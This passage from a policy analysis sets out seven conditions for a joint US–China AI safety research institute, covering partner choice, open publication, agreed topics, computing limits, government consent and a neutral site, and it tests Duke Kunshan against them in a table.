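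Private money would help, because a charity's grant does not bring federal funding rules with it. American foundations paid for Hecker's workshops and kept IIASA going. But private money would not protect the home university, whose other grants would still depend on the federal government's good will. State rules are another obstacle, since Texas bars professors at public universities from travelling to China for work.

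A Canadian or European university would find it easier to take part because it depends much less on American grants. Its staff would still have to follow American export rules when using American chips or software, and colleagues in the United States might hesitate to join them.

### The conditions

The precedents and the current rules suggest seven conditions.

The Chinese host should not be on any of the American lists, but the foreign partner should not rely on those lists alone. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the American and British AI safety institutes, advises against Peng Cheng Lab as an international partner because of its close military links, although the lab's researchers have worked on AI safety and its director has warned about severe AI accidents. The survey's five most promising partners include Shanghai AI Laboratory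 and a policy institute at Tsinghua, but not Wuhan University or East China Normal University, the partners of Duke and NYU. The best-known unlisted hosts therefore lack China's strongest safety teams and would probably have to invite people from elsewhere.

Publishing all research openly keeps the work within the American exemption for fundamental research and, as at IIASA, leaves little for a spy to steal. It also rules out secret test questions, so the institute could not do the most urgent safety work on biological weapons.

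The partners should agree on a short list of research topics before they hire anyone, starting with incident definitions and inspection methods, which are among the safest to share. But the limits can be too narrow. Officials restricted the nuclear lab exchange so much that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons researchers. The governments would do better to approve a few broad topics for several years and let the researchers choose projects within them.

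If each side used its own computers and worked only on models that anyone can download, the institute would avoid most questions about chip licences and remote access. It would also learn less about the newest models, which is a serious loss if those are the dangerous ones.

The energy centre's written plan for inventions is a good starting point for a safety institute, which could simplify it by releasing all its software and methods for anyone to use. The energy researchers' first joint agreement was for an open tool. Open release would not keep a method from an army, so the institute would have to rely on its topic list for that.

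Each government should give its consent in a public letter that names the institute and its topics. Even this is weak protection, since the State Department had authorised the nuclear exchange in writing and Congress was treating it as a scandal within five years. The partners should therefore also publish a yearly account of what each country gained, while people still remember the work. Such a record might have made the later argument over the word "beneficial" easier to settle.

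The institute could perhaps be based in a neutral third country, which would free staff from Chinese law while they worked and make it easier for Americans to attend. But Chinese scientists often need permission to travel, which is why Hecker's group moved its meetings to Beijing. A Singapore institute that Chinese researchers could seldom visit would be worse than a modest programme in Kunshan. The partners could write and test their methods in China, then meet in Singapore to check the results and decide what to publish.

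Duke Kunshan is a useful test case because its Chinese parent is unlisted and it already teaches AI.

| Condition | Duke Kunshan | Other joint institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted partner | Yes, so far | NYU Shanghai also meets it |
| Open publication only | No such rule is public, and it has hosted a commercial camera laboratory | None known |
| Approved safety topics | No | None known |
| No shared computing or unreleased models | No public rule, but a project could adopt one | Same |
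| Written plan for inventions | None is public | Some have had contracts, but none known for safety work |
| Consent from both governments | China approved the university, but Washington has not approved safety work there | None known |
| Third-country site | No | None, since all are in China |

No joint institute is known to have a list of safety topics or both governments' consent for AI safety work, and none can offer a neutral site without a partner elsewhere. Duke Kunshan could adopt the rules on publication, computing and inventions itself, and its partners could draft a list of topics. But Duke Kunshan could not obtain American consent on its own, and the US government is already investigating Duke's foreign funding.
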